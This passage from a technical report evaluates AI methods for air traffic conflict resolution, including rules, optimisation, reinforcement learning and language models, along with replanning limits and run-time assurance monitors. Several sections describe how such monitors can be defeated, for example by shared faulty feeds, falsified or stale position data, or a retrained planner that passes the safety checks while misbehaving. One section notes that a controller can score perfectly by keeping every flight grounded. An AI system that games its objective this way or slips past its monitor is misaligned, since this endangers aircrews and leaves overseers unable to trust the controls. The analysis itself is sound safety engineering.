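Uncertainty also makes the deadline earlier. With an allowance of two standard deviations, A and B could lose separation at about 118 seconds instead of 130, which leaves the AI controller only about a minute to decide.

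Paielli and Erzberger checked their formula against a million simulated encounters in each of 72 situations, and it was never wrong by more than 1.8 percentage points. This supports the mathematics, but the simulation assumed the same bell curve of errors as the formula, and real traffic may produce large errors more often. The formula also has no exact solution for climbing or descending aircraft.

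Newer methods take the uncertainty from the weather forecast. Forecasters run their models many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the simplest method simulates each pair of aircraft flying through every resulting forecast. If the aircraft conflict in 17 of 51 forecasts, the estimated probability of a conflict is one in three. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Methodology for Aircraft Conflict Detection Under Wind Uncertainty* (de la Mota, Cerezo-Magaña and colleagues, 2024) uses 51 forecasts to estimate the full distribution of distances between two aircraft, without assuming a bell curve. The method covers aircraft cruising at the same altitude.

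Operators can also reduce along-track error by giving aircraft target arrival times. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (2026) describes a model in which the flight computer adjusts the aircraft's speed to reach a point within about 10 seconds of a set time. At 250 metres per second, this is an error of about 2.5 km, compared with 9 km after 20 minutes without a target time. Setting arrival times at crossing points may therefore improve conflict detection more than refining the algorithm would.

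Drones have much less room for error. Rahman and colleagues used a minimum separation of 50 metres, a 15-second look-ahead and position reports accurate to 30 metres. When a loss of separation was exactly 15 seconds away, a single check detected it less than half the time. The software checks again at each update, so a later check may detect the conflict, but with less warning. Detection may be less reliable in practice, because the simulations used a standard deviation of 6 metres in each direction, while a 30-metre radius that contains 95% of errors implies about 12 metres.

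### Fixed rules

A rule computes a change in an aircraft's velocity directly from the geometry of the conflict. Rahman and colleagues compared two such rules. The "velocity obstacle" rule finds every velocity that would lead to a conflict and picks the nearest velocity that avoids one. The "modified voltage potential" rule pushes an aircraft directly away from where the other aircraft will be at closest approach.

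If only A reacted in the worked example, the second rule would reduce its eastward speed by about 36 metres per second and increase its northward speed by the same amount. A drone could easily make an equivalent change, but an airliner in cruise might not be able to slow down that much.

The voltage rule prevented more losses of separation than the other rule, especially between aircraft with similar velocities. The other rule makes the smallest change that avoids a conflict, which leaves the aircraft barely clear of it, so a small position error can bring the conflict back.

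Rule-based methods handle heavy traffic well. The number of pairs to check rises from 190 for 20 aircraft to 19,900 for 200, but Paielli and Erzberger's 1996 workstation needed only 0.6 milliseconds per pair. Engineers can explain each decision by showing which rule applied and with what numbers. They can also verify a rule for two aircraft across a fine grid of speeds and angles. Verification is harder with more aircraft, because avoiding one can push a flight towards another.

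### Mathematical optimisation

An optimiser plans for all the aircraft together, searching for the routes, levels and times that minimise combined fuel use and delay while keeping every pair at or above its minimum separation at all times. If each aircraft can pass left, right, above or below each other aircraft, ten aircraft have more than 10²⁷ possible arrangements. Solvers can rule out most of these without examining them, but Kent, De Ath and colleagues say in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) that such methods often struggle to keep up in busy airspace.

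The paths the software plans can reportedly look erratic to human controllers and be hard to put into standard radio phrases. The software can list its costs and constraints, but that rarely explains why it chose one plan over another with almost the same total cost.

An optimiser's results are easier to prove correct. A short, separate program can run the closest-approach calculation on every pair in the finished plan, however the optimiser found it. Some solvers can also prove that no acceptable plan exists. A commander would then know to delay the missile, provided the traffic model is right.

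An optimiser can resolve a conflict only if it is allowed to redirect an aircraft that can still change course. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) tested a search-based planner for an aircraft that had lost all thrust and had to glide through traffic to a runway. In more than 900 simulated landings, with traffic as dense as in two weeks of real flight records, 60% were free of conflicts, compared with 50.4% for a simpler planner. Many of the remaining conflicts occurred near the runway, where the gliding aircraft had no free path left. Only instructions to the other aircraft could have restored separation, and the same is true of conflicts with a missile in flight.

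### Agent Mallard

Agent Mallard combines rules with a search and is meant for airspace where airliners follow fixed, satellite-guided routes. Kent and colleagues, from the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK air traffic control provider NATS, published the design in January 2026.

Mallard reduces the number of options for resolving a conflict by limiting aircraft to three lanes, a centre line and one lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side. With about 20 levels, two aircraft have 3,600 possible combinations of lane and level. A human controller, who can choose any of 72 headings in 5-degree steps, has about 2 million combinations of heading and level for the same two aircraft. Aircraft in opposite outer lanes are 7 nautical miles apart, so each can drift 1 nautical mile towards the other and still keep the 5-mile minimum. Kent and colleagues call this separation a guarantee,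 but the navigation standard behind it requires aircraft to stay within 1 nautical mile of their lane for only 95% of flight time.

Every few seconds, Mallard takes in the position and flight plan of each aircraft in the sector or due there within 15 minutes. It then makes a first plan that gives each aircraft its most efficient route, ignoring other traffic.

It then simulates the next hour in BluebirdDT, a computer model of the airspace built with real operational data, varying the wind and the pilots' reaction times. It also checks what would happen if every aircraft lost radio contact for 15 minutes and kept following its last instruction.

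Mallard handles the earliest conflict first. It classifies the two aircraft by their climb or descent, relative heading and relative speed, then tries a ranked list of strategies drawn from expert controllers. For a head-on pair, it first tries moving both aircraft into outer lanes. Lower-ranked strategies include descending, climbing, swapping levels, and matching speeds with one aircraft behind the other.

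**Checking for knock-on effects.** Mallard changes only the part of the plan that caused the conflict, then simulates the whole sector again. If the simulation shows that sending A down 1,000 feet would create a conflict with a third aircraft, Mallard can resolve the new conflict or undo the descent and try a climb. Once Mallard has moved an aircraft right, it may not move that aircraft back left until the danger has passed, which prevents it from alternating between two bad solutions.

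Mallard accepts the first plan that keeps every aircraft apart in every simulation. It allows at most three changes in a row. If it finds no such plan, it alerts a human controller and sends the two conflicting aircraft to empty flight levels. Kent and colleagues count this outcome as a failure.

The accepted plan ties its instructions to events, as in "resume the route once the aircraft are 5 miles apart", so they stay correct if the wind changes. A human controller can trace each instruction to a conflict and a named strategy.

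The limit of three changes looks too low. Every conflict that Mallard resolves counts towards the published limit, so the search could fail when four unrelated conflicts occur in the same hour, even if each is easy to resolve. Raising the limit makes the search slower. With five strategies per conflict, a limit of three already allows up to 156 simulations of the sector, each repeated for different winds and reaction times.

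The hour-long look-ahead is also optimistic. At Paielli and Erzberger's rate of error, two aircraft on crossing routes that are forecast to collide in an hour have only a 26% chance of conflict. Forecasts have improved since 1996, but much of Mallard's work could still go toward conflicts that would never happen.

The simulated checks are useful for rejecting bad plans, but they don't prove that a plan is safe. If a plan passes 100 random variations, that shows with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 3% of the time.

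Much of Mallard is still a design. The team has built the plan structure, the link to BluebirdDT, the conflict detection, the main strategies for common conflicts and prototype displays. UK controllers who walked through examples said its logic broadly matched their own. In early tests on a few simple scenarios with isolated conflicts, Mallard resolved the conflicts without creating new ones.

Mallard is meant to support human controllers. Kent and colleagues have not yet run it on the full set of training scenarios, tested it on realistic traffic flows, measured its computing time or compared it with human controllers. They do not claim that it can handle dense clusters of aircraft or severe weather, and it has no published loss-of-separation rate.

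### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error in a simulator that scores its actions. In the multi-agent version, many aircraft learn at once. Training produces a neural network that takes in the positions and speeds of nearby traffic and outputs an action.

Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, simulated two delivery companies with ten drones each over a suburb of Dallas. One company's drones could fly at 45 metres per second and the other's at 30. The drones followed four routes, each about 10 km long, with two merging points and a crossing. They could speed up, slow down or hold their speed, but not turn or climb.

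Each company trained its own network over 2,500 simulated runs. A drone lost 1 point if it came within 100 metres of another, which counts as a near mid-air collision, and smaller amounts at distances up to 500 metres. It also lost 0.0001 points for every 3-second step in the air. A drone that spent one step 300 metres from another lost 0.05 points, the same penalty as for 25 minutes of delay. Whoever sets these penalties is making a safety decision, and in military airspace they would also have to set the penalty for delaying a missile.

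Sharifi and colleagues then measured the results over 300 runs:

| Control of the fast fleet / slow fleet | Near mid-air collisions per run | Average flight time, fast / slow fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Rules / rules | 0.77 | 5.9 / 7.1 minutes |
| Learned / learned | 0.22 | 7.2 / 8.9 minutes |
| Learned / rules | 0.006 | 6.6 / 7.6 minutes |

Fleets using learned software had 71% fewer near-collisions than fleets using a strong set of hand-written rules, but their flights took about a quarter longer. Combining one learned fleet with one rule-based fleet was much safer still, and quicker than combining two learned fleets. A likely reason is that the rules stayed fixed during training, so the learning fleet trained alongside predictable aircraft. Approvers should therefore be wary of evidence from one company's software flying alone, since a competitor's update could change the result.

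Even 0.22 per run is about one near-collision for every 12 flight hours. The researchers forced the drones into bottlenecks, so ordinary traffic should do better, but this rate is far above any aviation safety target. They didn't report how often drones came within the 500-metre limit without a near-collision.

Other studies have similar limits. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) reports a near-collision rate close to zero but leaves changes of heading and altitude to future work. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025), the proposed method had the lowest share of near-collisions where eight drone routes merged, but the test used only 25 random runs.

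*Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) simulated about 36 aircraft at a time, but the software controlled only one, in steps of about 30 seconds. The crossing pair in the worked example closes by 10.6 km in that time. Unless the simulator also checks between steps, it could miss a brief loss of separation.

A trained network is fast, and each aircraft can run its own copy, so computing time grows in proportion to traffic. Safety may decline as traffic grows, so a network trained with 20 drones needs to be tested again with 200. Engineers can see which neighbouring aircraft influenced an action, but the network does not output a reason for it. Verification relies mainly on many simulations or on run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor overrides the network if its next action would break a safety limit.

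### Language-model controllers

A language model takes in a written description of the traffic and produces an instruction as text. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on more than 38,000 examples of the actions that a set of hand-written rules would select. Its output matched the rules' action 88% of the time, up from 27% before training.

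Ten drones controlled by the model then flew among 15 to 20 that followed the rules. Across three traffic layouts, near-collisions involving the model's drones fell from 3.4–4.0 per run before training to 1.0–1.9 after it. In the hardest layout, only about half of the model's drones finished without a near-collision. Each figure comes from just ten runs.

The study doesn't test the original rules in the same traffic, which would be the most useful comparison. A model that learns by copying rules is unlikely to beat them, and the rules are faster and easier to check. The model takes about 0.2 seconds per drone, so if it handled drones one after another, 30 would take 6 seconds and 200 would take 40. In 0.2 seconds it can output only a few words, which is enough to give an action but not a reason. Adding a reason would take longer, and a language model's explanation may not describe what actually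 produced the action, even if it is plausible.

Larger models have done poorly at a related task. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on conversations between controllers and pilots, and the largest open model did worst. The best setup scored 0.31 out of 1 for how closely its wording matched a real controller's. This measure is crude because two controllers can give equally safe instructions in different words. But the study also found that models often sounded right while making wrong decisions, and that their mistakes built up over a conversation.

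The study recommends keeping current models out of the control loop and using them to draft routine messages, support training or screen recordings. That seems right because, although better models may choose better actions, an approver would still have no practical way to verify every response to every wording of the same situation.

### Matching the method to the airspace

In the two drone studies by Sharifi and colleagues, one fleet is only 1.5 times as fast as the other, while a Mach 5 vehicle is about 50 times as fast as the slower drones. Every drone in the reinforcement-learning study shares its position and speed, and neither study includes weapons fire or aircraft that refuse to cooperate. ASTARTE's simulated battle included weapons fire, but DARPA published no conflict counts from it.

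The safest starting point for mixed airspace is to plan the fast and dangerous traffic in advance, handle the rest with rules, and run a separate check on every change. A learned method should outperform those rules in the same traffic before anyone accepts the extra work of verifying it.

| Airspace | Time available | Proof required | Method to start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed routes, cooperative airliners | 10 minutes or more | A traceable reason for each instruction, and a simulated check of the whole sector | Ranked strategies with a search, as in Mallard |
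| Free routes, a moderate number of aircraft | 10 minutes or more | A separate check that every pair keeps its minimum | Optimisation, with rules as the fallback |
| Missile launches and hypersonic flights | Before launch | Proof that all other traffic stays outside the reserved volume, with margins for error | Optimisation of routes and launch times |
| Crossing aircraft already in conflict | 1 to 3 minutes | Tests across the full range of speeds, angles and position errors | Fixed rules |
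| Dense, cooperative drones | Seconds to a minute | The same tests, plus large simulations with other companies' software | Fixed rules, or a learned method under run-time assurance |
| Aircraft that do not share their position or obey instructions | Whatever the sensors allow | Safety against the worst turn the aircraft could make | Fixed rules with larger margins, moving only the cooperative traffic |
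| Routine messages and training | No safety deadline | A person reads each message before anyone sends it | Language model outside the control loop |

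## Limiting how the AI controller replans and reprioritises

A plan that keeps every flight apart at noon may no longer do so a minute later, because a helicopter runs late or a weapons battery gets a new target. An AI controller therefore has to change its plans, but a crew has to read and acknowledge each change, and every other planner nearby has to react to it. Approvers need to limit how often plans change and, separately, who or what may change the rules used to make them.

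### Three kinds of adaptation

The mildest kind of replanning is recomputing a plan with fixed software. If a helicopter slows down, the same program runs again with the new speed. An approver can test the software once, across the range of traffic it will meet, and the approval then covers every later plan. *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) notes that existing planners of this type look ahead over a limited window and recalculate at intervals, so they need a tactical layer underneath to keep aircraft apart.

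Even a small change to the controller's priorities can reverse its results without any change to the program. If a commander ranks artillery above helicopters, the helicopters wait whenever the two conflict. *Declarative Problem Solving in UAM Strategic Deconfliction* (2026) describes a flight planner whose users can swap the measure of a good plan, or rank several measures in order. Approvers should therefore approve a short list of rankings, have each one tested, and require the software to log every switch between them. Who may order a switch is a matter of command authority.

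Learning new parameters in service is the most serious kind of change, because the software handling traffic is then no longer the software that passed its tests. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which stays as its designer left it, from "learning" AI, which adapts during operation, and calls for different safety methods for each. According to Urban Air Mobility News, the FAA says developers can establish the safety of learned AI during design and validation. Learning AI may adapt in ways that weaken its "original safety profile", according to a passage quoted by Military & Aerospace Electronics.

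European regulators are cautious even about AI that stays fixed. In its 2024 guidance, EASA said it would initially accept no machine learning in air traffic software at the two most demanding of its four assurance levels, and left reinforcement learning for later. EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning in a draft that was open for comment until 12 August. In a paper prepared for a September conference, EASA (2026) warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and lists configuration control among the evidence that regulators need. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, has listed the end of 2026 as the target date for its machine-learning standard.

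An AI controller for mixed traffic should not learn in service. Developers can record what happens, retrain a copy on the ground, and release it as a new version with its own tests. However, the software may then stay out of date for weeks after an enemy changes tactics.

Freezing a network's parameters ensures that the same input gives the same output, but the traffic can still become unstable because each output changes the traffic, which becomes the next input.

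### Two planners and two corridors

Suppose an Army planner is routing two helicopters and an Air Force planner is routing a drone. Both flights can use a west corridor or an east one, and both start with the west. The planners exchange routes every 30 seconds. The helicopters will reach the corridor entrances after 100 seconds and the drone after 115. (Assume that crews receive new routes at once.)

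Each planner adds 3 minutes to the travel time for any corridor the other flight is using, because its own flight would have to wait that long for the corridor to clear. The east corridor takes 1 minute longer for the helicopters and 2.5 minutes longer for the drone.

At the first exchange, both planners detect that the west corridor is occupied and the east one is free, so both reroute their flights east. Thirty seconds later, both detect that the east corridor is occupied and switch back. They switch east again at 60 seconds and west again at 90, when the helicopters are 10 seconds from the west entrance with the drone close behind. The planners have no bugs, but they don't use the earlier reversals to change how they plan. Each planner's log shows four consecutive plans with no conflict, because each plan avoided the other flight's last known route.

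A fixed order of precedence stops this at the first exchange. If the drone must always give way, the helicopters stay west and the drone goes east. This delays the drone by 2.5 minutes, although moving the helicopters would have delayed them by only 1 minute. The Army planner also no longer adjusts its plan for the drone, so someone needs the power to reverse the precedence if the east corridor closes.

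Requiring a minimum gain before switching can also stop it. Leaving the shared west corridor saves the helicopters a 3-minute wait but adds a 1-minute detour, a gain of 2 minutes. The drone would gain only half a minute. If a planner may switch only for a gain of at least 1 minute, the helicopters move and the drone stays. This works only because the threshold falls between the two gains. Both flights would move if the threshold were 15 seconds, and neither would if it were 3 minutes. The rule also gives up every saving under a minute, which could add up to more than three hours across 200 flights. No threshold should stop a planner from removing a conflict that is about to become a loss of separation.

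A freeze horizon is the time ahead within which a plan may change only to avoid a collision. If both plans freeze 60 seconds before the entrance, the helicopters' plan freezes at 40 seconds and the drone's at 55. Both flights are then planning to go west, so freezing the plans preserves the conflict. Both planners can then invoke the collision exception and start alternating again, with less time left. Staggering the horizons solves this problem. If the drone's plan freezes only 45 seconds before the entrance, its planner can still respond to the exchange at 60 seconds, when the helicopters' plan is already frozen, and moves the drone east.

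| Rule | Plan changes, helicopters / drone | Extra flight time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 4 | None | Both flights enter the west corridor |
| Drone gives way | 0 / 1 | 2.5 minutes | Separate corridors |
| Minimum gain of 1 minute | 1 / 0 | 1 minute | Separate corridors |
| Same freeze horizon, 60 seconds | 2 / 2 | None | Both flights stay in conflict |
| Staggered freeze, 60 / 45 seconds | 2 / 3 | 2.5 minutes | Separate corridors |

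Freezing also delays urgent requests. In the missile example at the start of this report, the helicopters reach the launch column after about 100 seconds and may not leave until 185 seconds. With a 60-second freeze, a crew that asks to launch at 45 seconds can't have the helicopters moved and may have to wait 140 seconds.

Precedence is the rule to start with because it is the only one of the three that works regardless of the timing or the size of the gains. Requiring a minimum gain is useful for changes that only save time, and a short freeze gives crews a route they can rely on. All three rules depend on both services loading the same settings.

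### When a fix creates another conflict

An aircraft that moves out of one conflict can enter another, and fixing that one can cause a third. *Stability of Spatially Distributed, Intersecting Aircraft Flows Under Sequential Conflict Resolution Schemes* (2010) calls this the domino effect. If each fix creates r new conflicts on average, and r is less than 1, one original conflict leads to this many fixes in total:

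total fixes = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

At r = 0.1 the total is 1.1, at 0.5 it is 2, and at 0.9 it is 10. If r reaches 1, the chain may never end. Since r tends to rise with traffic, software that works well in light traffic can fail suddenly in heavy traffic. The 2010 study models an endless stream of aircraft so that any domino effect will appear. A test with 20 aircraft may miss one because the chain runs out of aircraft to move.

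The usual defence is to recheck the whole sector after each fix, as Agent Mallard does. Mallard also resolves the earliest conflict first. Kent and colleagues argue that this may remove later conflicts and so avoid unnecessary changes.

Resolving the earliest conflict first is not always safest. *From Single Aircraft to Communities* (2022) gives an example in which two aircraft are about to conflict, and slightly later a third aircraft will conflict with two others at once. A human controller who starts with the earlier pair may not finish before the later, harder conflict begins. Software computes faster, but crews still need time to carry out its instructions, so the software should at least compare both orders when the conflicts overlap.

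Layers can disturb each other in a similar way. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023) combined a planner that sets departure times with learned software that changes speeds in flight. The planner uses fixed flying times, so every speed change makes its predicted arrivals less accurate. On a complex network, these errors can accumulate. For example, a drone that slows from 30 to 27 metres per second over a 10 km route arrives 37 seconds late. If the planner responds by moving other flights, the speed-control software has new conflicts to solve. The study suggests planning with a range of arrival times instead of a single one.

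### Priority failures

A priority rule can fail even when no plans conflict, for example when minor flights block an urgent one. Under the drone standard described earlier, the shared directory can reject a provider's plan as out of date, and the provider must then spend time rechecking it.

Jessen (2025), in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, simulated a new airspace restriction at MIT Lincoln Laboratory that forced 40 flights still on the ground to replan through two providers. At the same moment, an airborne drone could no longer keep to its plan. It had 60 seconds to get a new one before it had to declare a contingency, which could mean ending the flight early.

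When the 40 requests arrived within 30 seconds, providers kept invalidating each other's checks, and a check took nearly 30 seconds (leaving out the slowest 5%). The airborne drone could lose half its time before anyone had computed a route, accepted it or sent it to the aircraft. The simulation covered only one scenario and did not try to reroute flights or negotiate, so the 30 seconds is not a forecast for real networks. Still, 40 flights is few, and Jessen concludes that such networks need a way to prioritise or synchronise requests. An AI controller could pause routine filings while it checks an airborne one, delaying flights still on the ground by a few seconds.

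Connection speed also affected who could fly. At first, one flight always lost its place. As Jessen slowed the other provider's connection, that flight kept its place more often, even though the two flights conflicted only indirectly, through other flights. A cyberattack, or a company moving its servers closer to the directory, could therefore change the order of priority without anyone deciding to.

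According to *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021), first come, first served also disadvantages operators who have to plan at short notice. Air ambulances and artillery are examples. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (2025) cites earlier work in which the time of filing led to unequal delays between fleets.

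Strict ranking protects urgent flights but can leave the lowest class waiting indefinitely. Suppose a corridor can take 12 flights an hour, and 11 higher-priority flights arrive each hour. That leaves one slot an hour for supply drones, so the third drone in the queue waits about three hours. If 12 higher-priority flights arrive every hour, no supply drone ever leaves.

The standard remedy for a flight stuck behind higher-priority traffic is to raise its priority as it waits. If priority classes are 20 points apart and a flight gains 1 point a minute, a supply drone that has waited 20 minutes has the same priority as a new arrival in the next class up. The points need a cap, because otherwise the drone would eventually outrank a new medical evacuation flight. A flight that reaches the cap can get stuck again, and a person should then decide how to handle it.

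False urgency claims are hard to prevent because crews lose nothing by making them. If crews mark 10 of 20 requests as urgent but only 2 are, the software can't identify those 2. Charging for priority would discourage false claims, but *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* reports the objection that auctions favour operators with more money. Checking each claim before accepting it would delay the response to real emergencies. It seems better to take the priority from the mission order where there is one, accept other claims immediately, and audit them afterwards.

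The software's own objective can also lead to excessive delay. An AI controller penalised only for losses of separation can get a perfect score by keeping everything on the ground. The penalties in the drone simulation by Sharifi and colleagues gave delay very little weight, and the learned fleets flew more slowly than the rule-based ones. Delay can also replace one danger with another, for example by keeping helicopters within range of enemy guns. An approver should ask for completed flights per hour alongside every safety figure.

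| Failure | What the logs show |
|---|---|
| Alternating plans | A flight returns to a route it gave up minutes earlier, often at the same interval as the data exchange |
| Fixes that create new conflicts | New conflicts involve aircraft that the software has just moved |
| Low-priority flights delayed without end | The longest wait keeps growing while the average barely changes |
| Urgent flights blocked by minor ones | Urgent requests take longer whenever routine filings surge |
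| False urgency claims | An operator's share of urgent claims rises in heavy traffic, and its "urgent" flights then loiter |
| Objectives that reward delay | Losses of separation fall, and so do completed flights per hour |

Most of these signs would be missing from a log of only the final plans, so the log also needs to keep superseded plans, the reason for each change and the time each request arrived.

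### Run-time assurance, step by step

A plan can still be dangerous even when limits on replanning keep it steady. Run-time assurance guards against this with the verified monitor mentioned earlier. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out the parts of a run-time assurance system. It is mainly for drones but may also apply to ground systems.

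Take the helicopters flying towards a closed launch column at about 60 metres per second, or 66 at most.

**The safe set** contains every situation from which the backup can still keep the helicopters out. If the human controller and the crew need 15 seconds to pass on and obey an instruction, the helicopters may cover 990 metres. Turning away at a bank of 20 degrees takes another 1,220 metres. A position report that is 30 seconds old may be wrong by 180 metres. The total is about 2.4 km, so the safe set can be a formula:

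h = distance to the column − 2.4 km, which must not fall below zero

The monitor checks the incoming data, then predicts where the helicopters will be at the next check, 5 seconds later, if they follow the AI controller's instruction.

**The switching condition** compares that prediction with the safe set, as *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes:

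if h ≥ 0 at the predicted position, send the AI controller's instruction; otherwise, send the backup instruction

When the helicopters are 2.8 km from the column, they could be 2.47 km away by the next check, so the monitor allows the AI controller's instruction. At the next check, the monitor predicts a distance of 2.14 km by the check after that, so it switches to the backup.

**The backup controller** gives a fixed instruction, here to turn away and hold outside the column. Under F3269, the monitor, switch and backup must have the level of proof the safety assessment requires, but the AI controller need not.

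**Return to normal** needs a stricter test than the switch did. If the AI controller regained control at 2.4 km, the system could alternate between the two sources every few seconds, which ASTM calls chattering. To prevent this, the monitor might wait until the helicopters are 3.5 km away and the AI controller's instructions have been safe for a minute, although this would delay the helicopters somewhat.

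A formula can define the safe set for a fixed column, but one is harder to write for moving traffic. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) instead simulates the backup over a limited period and switches to it unless the simulated path stays safe throughout. This is more flexible, but a path that is safe for 60 seconds may leave the aircraft with no safe option after 90. The backup should end somewhere the aircraft can stay, such as an empty holding area.

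The US Air Force already uses run-time assurance on F-16 fighters. When a crash into the ground is imminent, the software takes control from the pilot, flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands control back once the aircraft is clear. ASTM uses this kind of system as an example, with the pilot in the role an AI would fill. This is encouraging evidence, but the F-16 system only has to avoid mapped, stationary ground, while an airspace controller has to separate aircraft that move and may take avoiding action themselves.

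F3269 also lets developers upgrade the AI after certification with fewer changes to the approval, since the monitor stays the same. This gives them an incentive to let the AI learn in service behind the monitor. Because the monitor enforces only safety limits, a retrained planner could pass every check while alternating between two corridors or never releasing a supply drone.

### Where run-time assurance can fail

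F3269 includes a case in which the backup can't keep the system within its limits. The standard defines coverage as the situations in which the monitor can detect the danger and a backup can deal with it, and it forbids use outside those situations. For a missile, the safe action is to withhold the launch, which is impossible once the missile has left. A monitor for weapons therefore has to control permission to fire, because it can do little about the weapon after launch.

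An aircraft can also run out of safe options gradually. Suppose the helicopters have fuel for 20 minutes and are holding outside a column that will stay closed for 25. A monitor that checks only for collisions would detect no problem until the fuel had almost gone. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most run-time checks cover immediate safety, and it adds a check that a command leaves the vehicle enough of its budget to finish its task. That research concerns cars, but an AI controller needs the same check for fuel.

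The monitor also needs accurate positions for all traffic. F3269 requires it to test incoming data for impossible values and for consistency with known behaviour. If a helicopter's reported position jumps 3 km in 10 seconds, for example, the data is wrong. A slow drift would pass that test, and so might deliberately false position data. A report that is 30 seconds old but carries a fresh time stamp would put the helicopters nearly 2 km from their true position and use up most of the 2.4 km margin. If the monitor and the AI controller share one radar feed, a fault in that feed disables both (a common-cause failure). The monitor should have at least one data source of its own, but it still can't protect a helicopter from a drone that no sensor has detected.

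The hardest problem is that backups can conflict with each other. F3269 covers several run-time assurance systems together only if their outputs are independent, meaning they don't compete to supply the same data. Two aircraft with separate monitors can meet that condition because each monitor commands only its own aircraft, but the aircraft can still turn into each other's path.

*Integrating Opinion Dynamics into Safety Control for Decentralized Airplane Encounter Resolution* (2025) cites traffic simulations in which equipping every aeroplane with collision-avoidance software led to something like a deadlock. Symmetrical encounters are especially difficult because both aircraft react in the same way and neither gets past. The paper's method lets two aeroplanes settle which way each will go without fixed rules or radio messages. The paper presents proofs and extensive simulations to show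 that the two stay safe and don't block each other. These results cover only pairs of aircraft, and a turn that is safe for one pair may be unsafe for another.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a backup that searches for a new safe path. If it can't find one, the aircraft follows the last safe path the backup found until it reaches a place where it can remain. In shared airspace, this works only if all other traffic has kept clear of that path.

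The AI controller could therefore publish a backup for each flight and check it along with the plan. Each pair of aircraft needs four comparisons, because either aircraft may be following its plan or its backup. Twenty aircraft form 190 pairs and so need 760 comparisons, which would take Paielli and Erzberger's 1996 workstation about half a second. Backups that start at different moments need more comparisons. Computing time is less of an obstacle than space, since airspace reserved for backups can't carry other traffic. If there isn't room for every flight's backup, the AI controller should admit fewer flights.

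### Example acceptance limits

The limits below are illustrative and do not come from any regulator or standard. A real project would have to set its own based on its traffic and safety target.

| Measure | Illustrative limit | If the software exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan changes per flight, apart from collision avoidance | 2 in any 10 minutes | Keep the current plan if it is safe, and alert the human controller |
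| Returns to a route given up in the last 5 minutes | 1 per 1,000 flights | Check that all planners use the same precedence |
| Longest wait in the air | 10 minutes, or half the spare fuel if that is less | The human controller decides who goes next |
| Longest wait on the ground | 60 minutes | The same |
| Secondary conflicts | 1 per 50 fixes, and none with under 2 minutes' warning | Reduce traffic and investigate |
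| Time to check an urgent airborne request | 10 seconds, with 40 routine requests waiting | Pause routine requests |
| Switches to the backup | 1 per flight | Leave the backup in control and alert the human controller |

None of these limits may block a manoeuvre that prevents a collision, so a flight that has used both its changes must still turn if that is needed to avoid one.

Testers should measure the limits in the heaviest traffic the approval will allow, because most of these failures don't show up in averages over quiet days. To show with 95% confidence that secondary conflicts occur in fewer than 1 in 50 fixes, they need about 150 independent fixes with none, or about 240 if one occurs.

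## Dividing decisions between the AI controller, the human controller and the pilot

When the software exceeds one of the limits above, the remedy is often to alert the human controller. This works only if the controller has the authority and time to act. An approver therefore has to establish in advance who can make each decision and until what point.

### Four ways to share a decision

If the AI controller calculates that a helicopter should turn left to avoid a drone, it can display the turn as advice and leave the human controller to give the instruction. Alternatively, it can send the instruction itself once the human controller consents, after a set delay unless the human controller vetoes it, or immediately without review.

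| Arrangement | If the human controller does nothing | Closest EASA level |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | No instruction goes out | 1 |
| Action after consent | No instruction goes out | 1 or 2 |
| Action unless vetoed | The instruction goes out | 2 |
| Action without review | The instruction goes out | 3 |

EASA grades AI from Level 0 to Level 3 by its relationship to the person using it. Level 0 analyses information without a link to a decision. Level 1 supports a person's decision, Level 2 makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's latest draft, divides Level 3 into 3A, where a person watches from a distance and steps in when alerted, and 3B, where no one watches or steps in.

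Software that acts only after a person consents is hard to classify. The person still makes every decision, as at Level 1, but the software carries it out, which is closer to Level 2. A developer should agree on the classification with the regulator early, because it affects how much evidence the project needs.

Level 3 is the least settled. EASA's 2024 guidance stops at Level 2, and the rules it proposed in November 2025 also prepare the industry for Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace. Level 3 first appeared in the guidance in the non-binding draft of June 2026. The draft includes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system monitors the AI in place of a person. This resembles the run-time monitor described earlier, and it would have the same weakness if the independent system and the AI relied on the same faulty data.

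None of the levels specifies how much time the person has to respond. A system that allows four seconds for a veto could still count as Level 2. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that regulators ask whether the person's role is realistic when things go wrong.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard was flying west over southern Germany at 36,000 feet. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north at the same level. They collided near the town of Überlingen, and all 71 people died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minutes from flight recorders, radar and radio.

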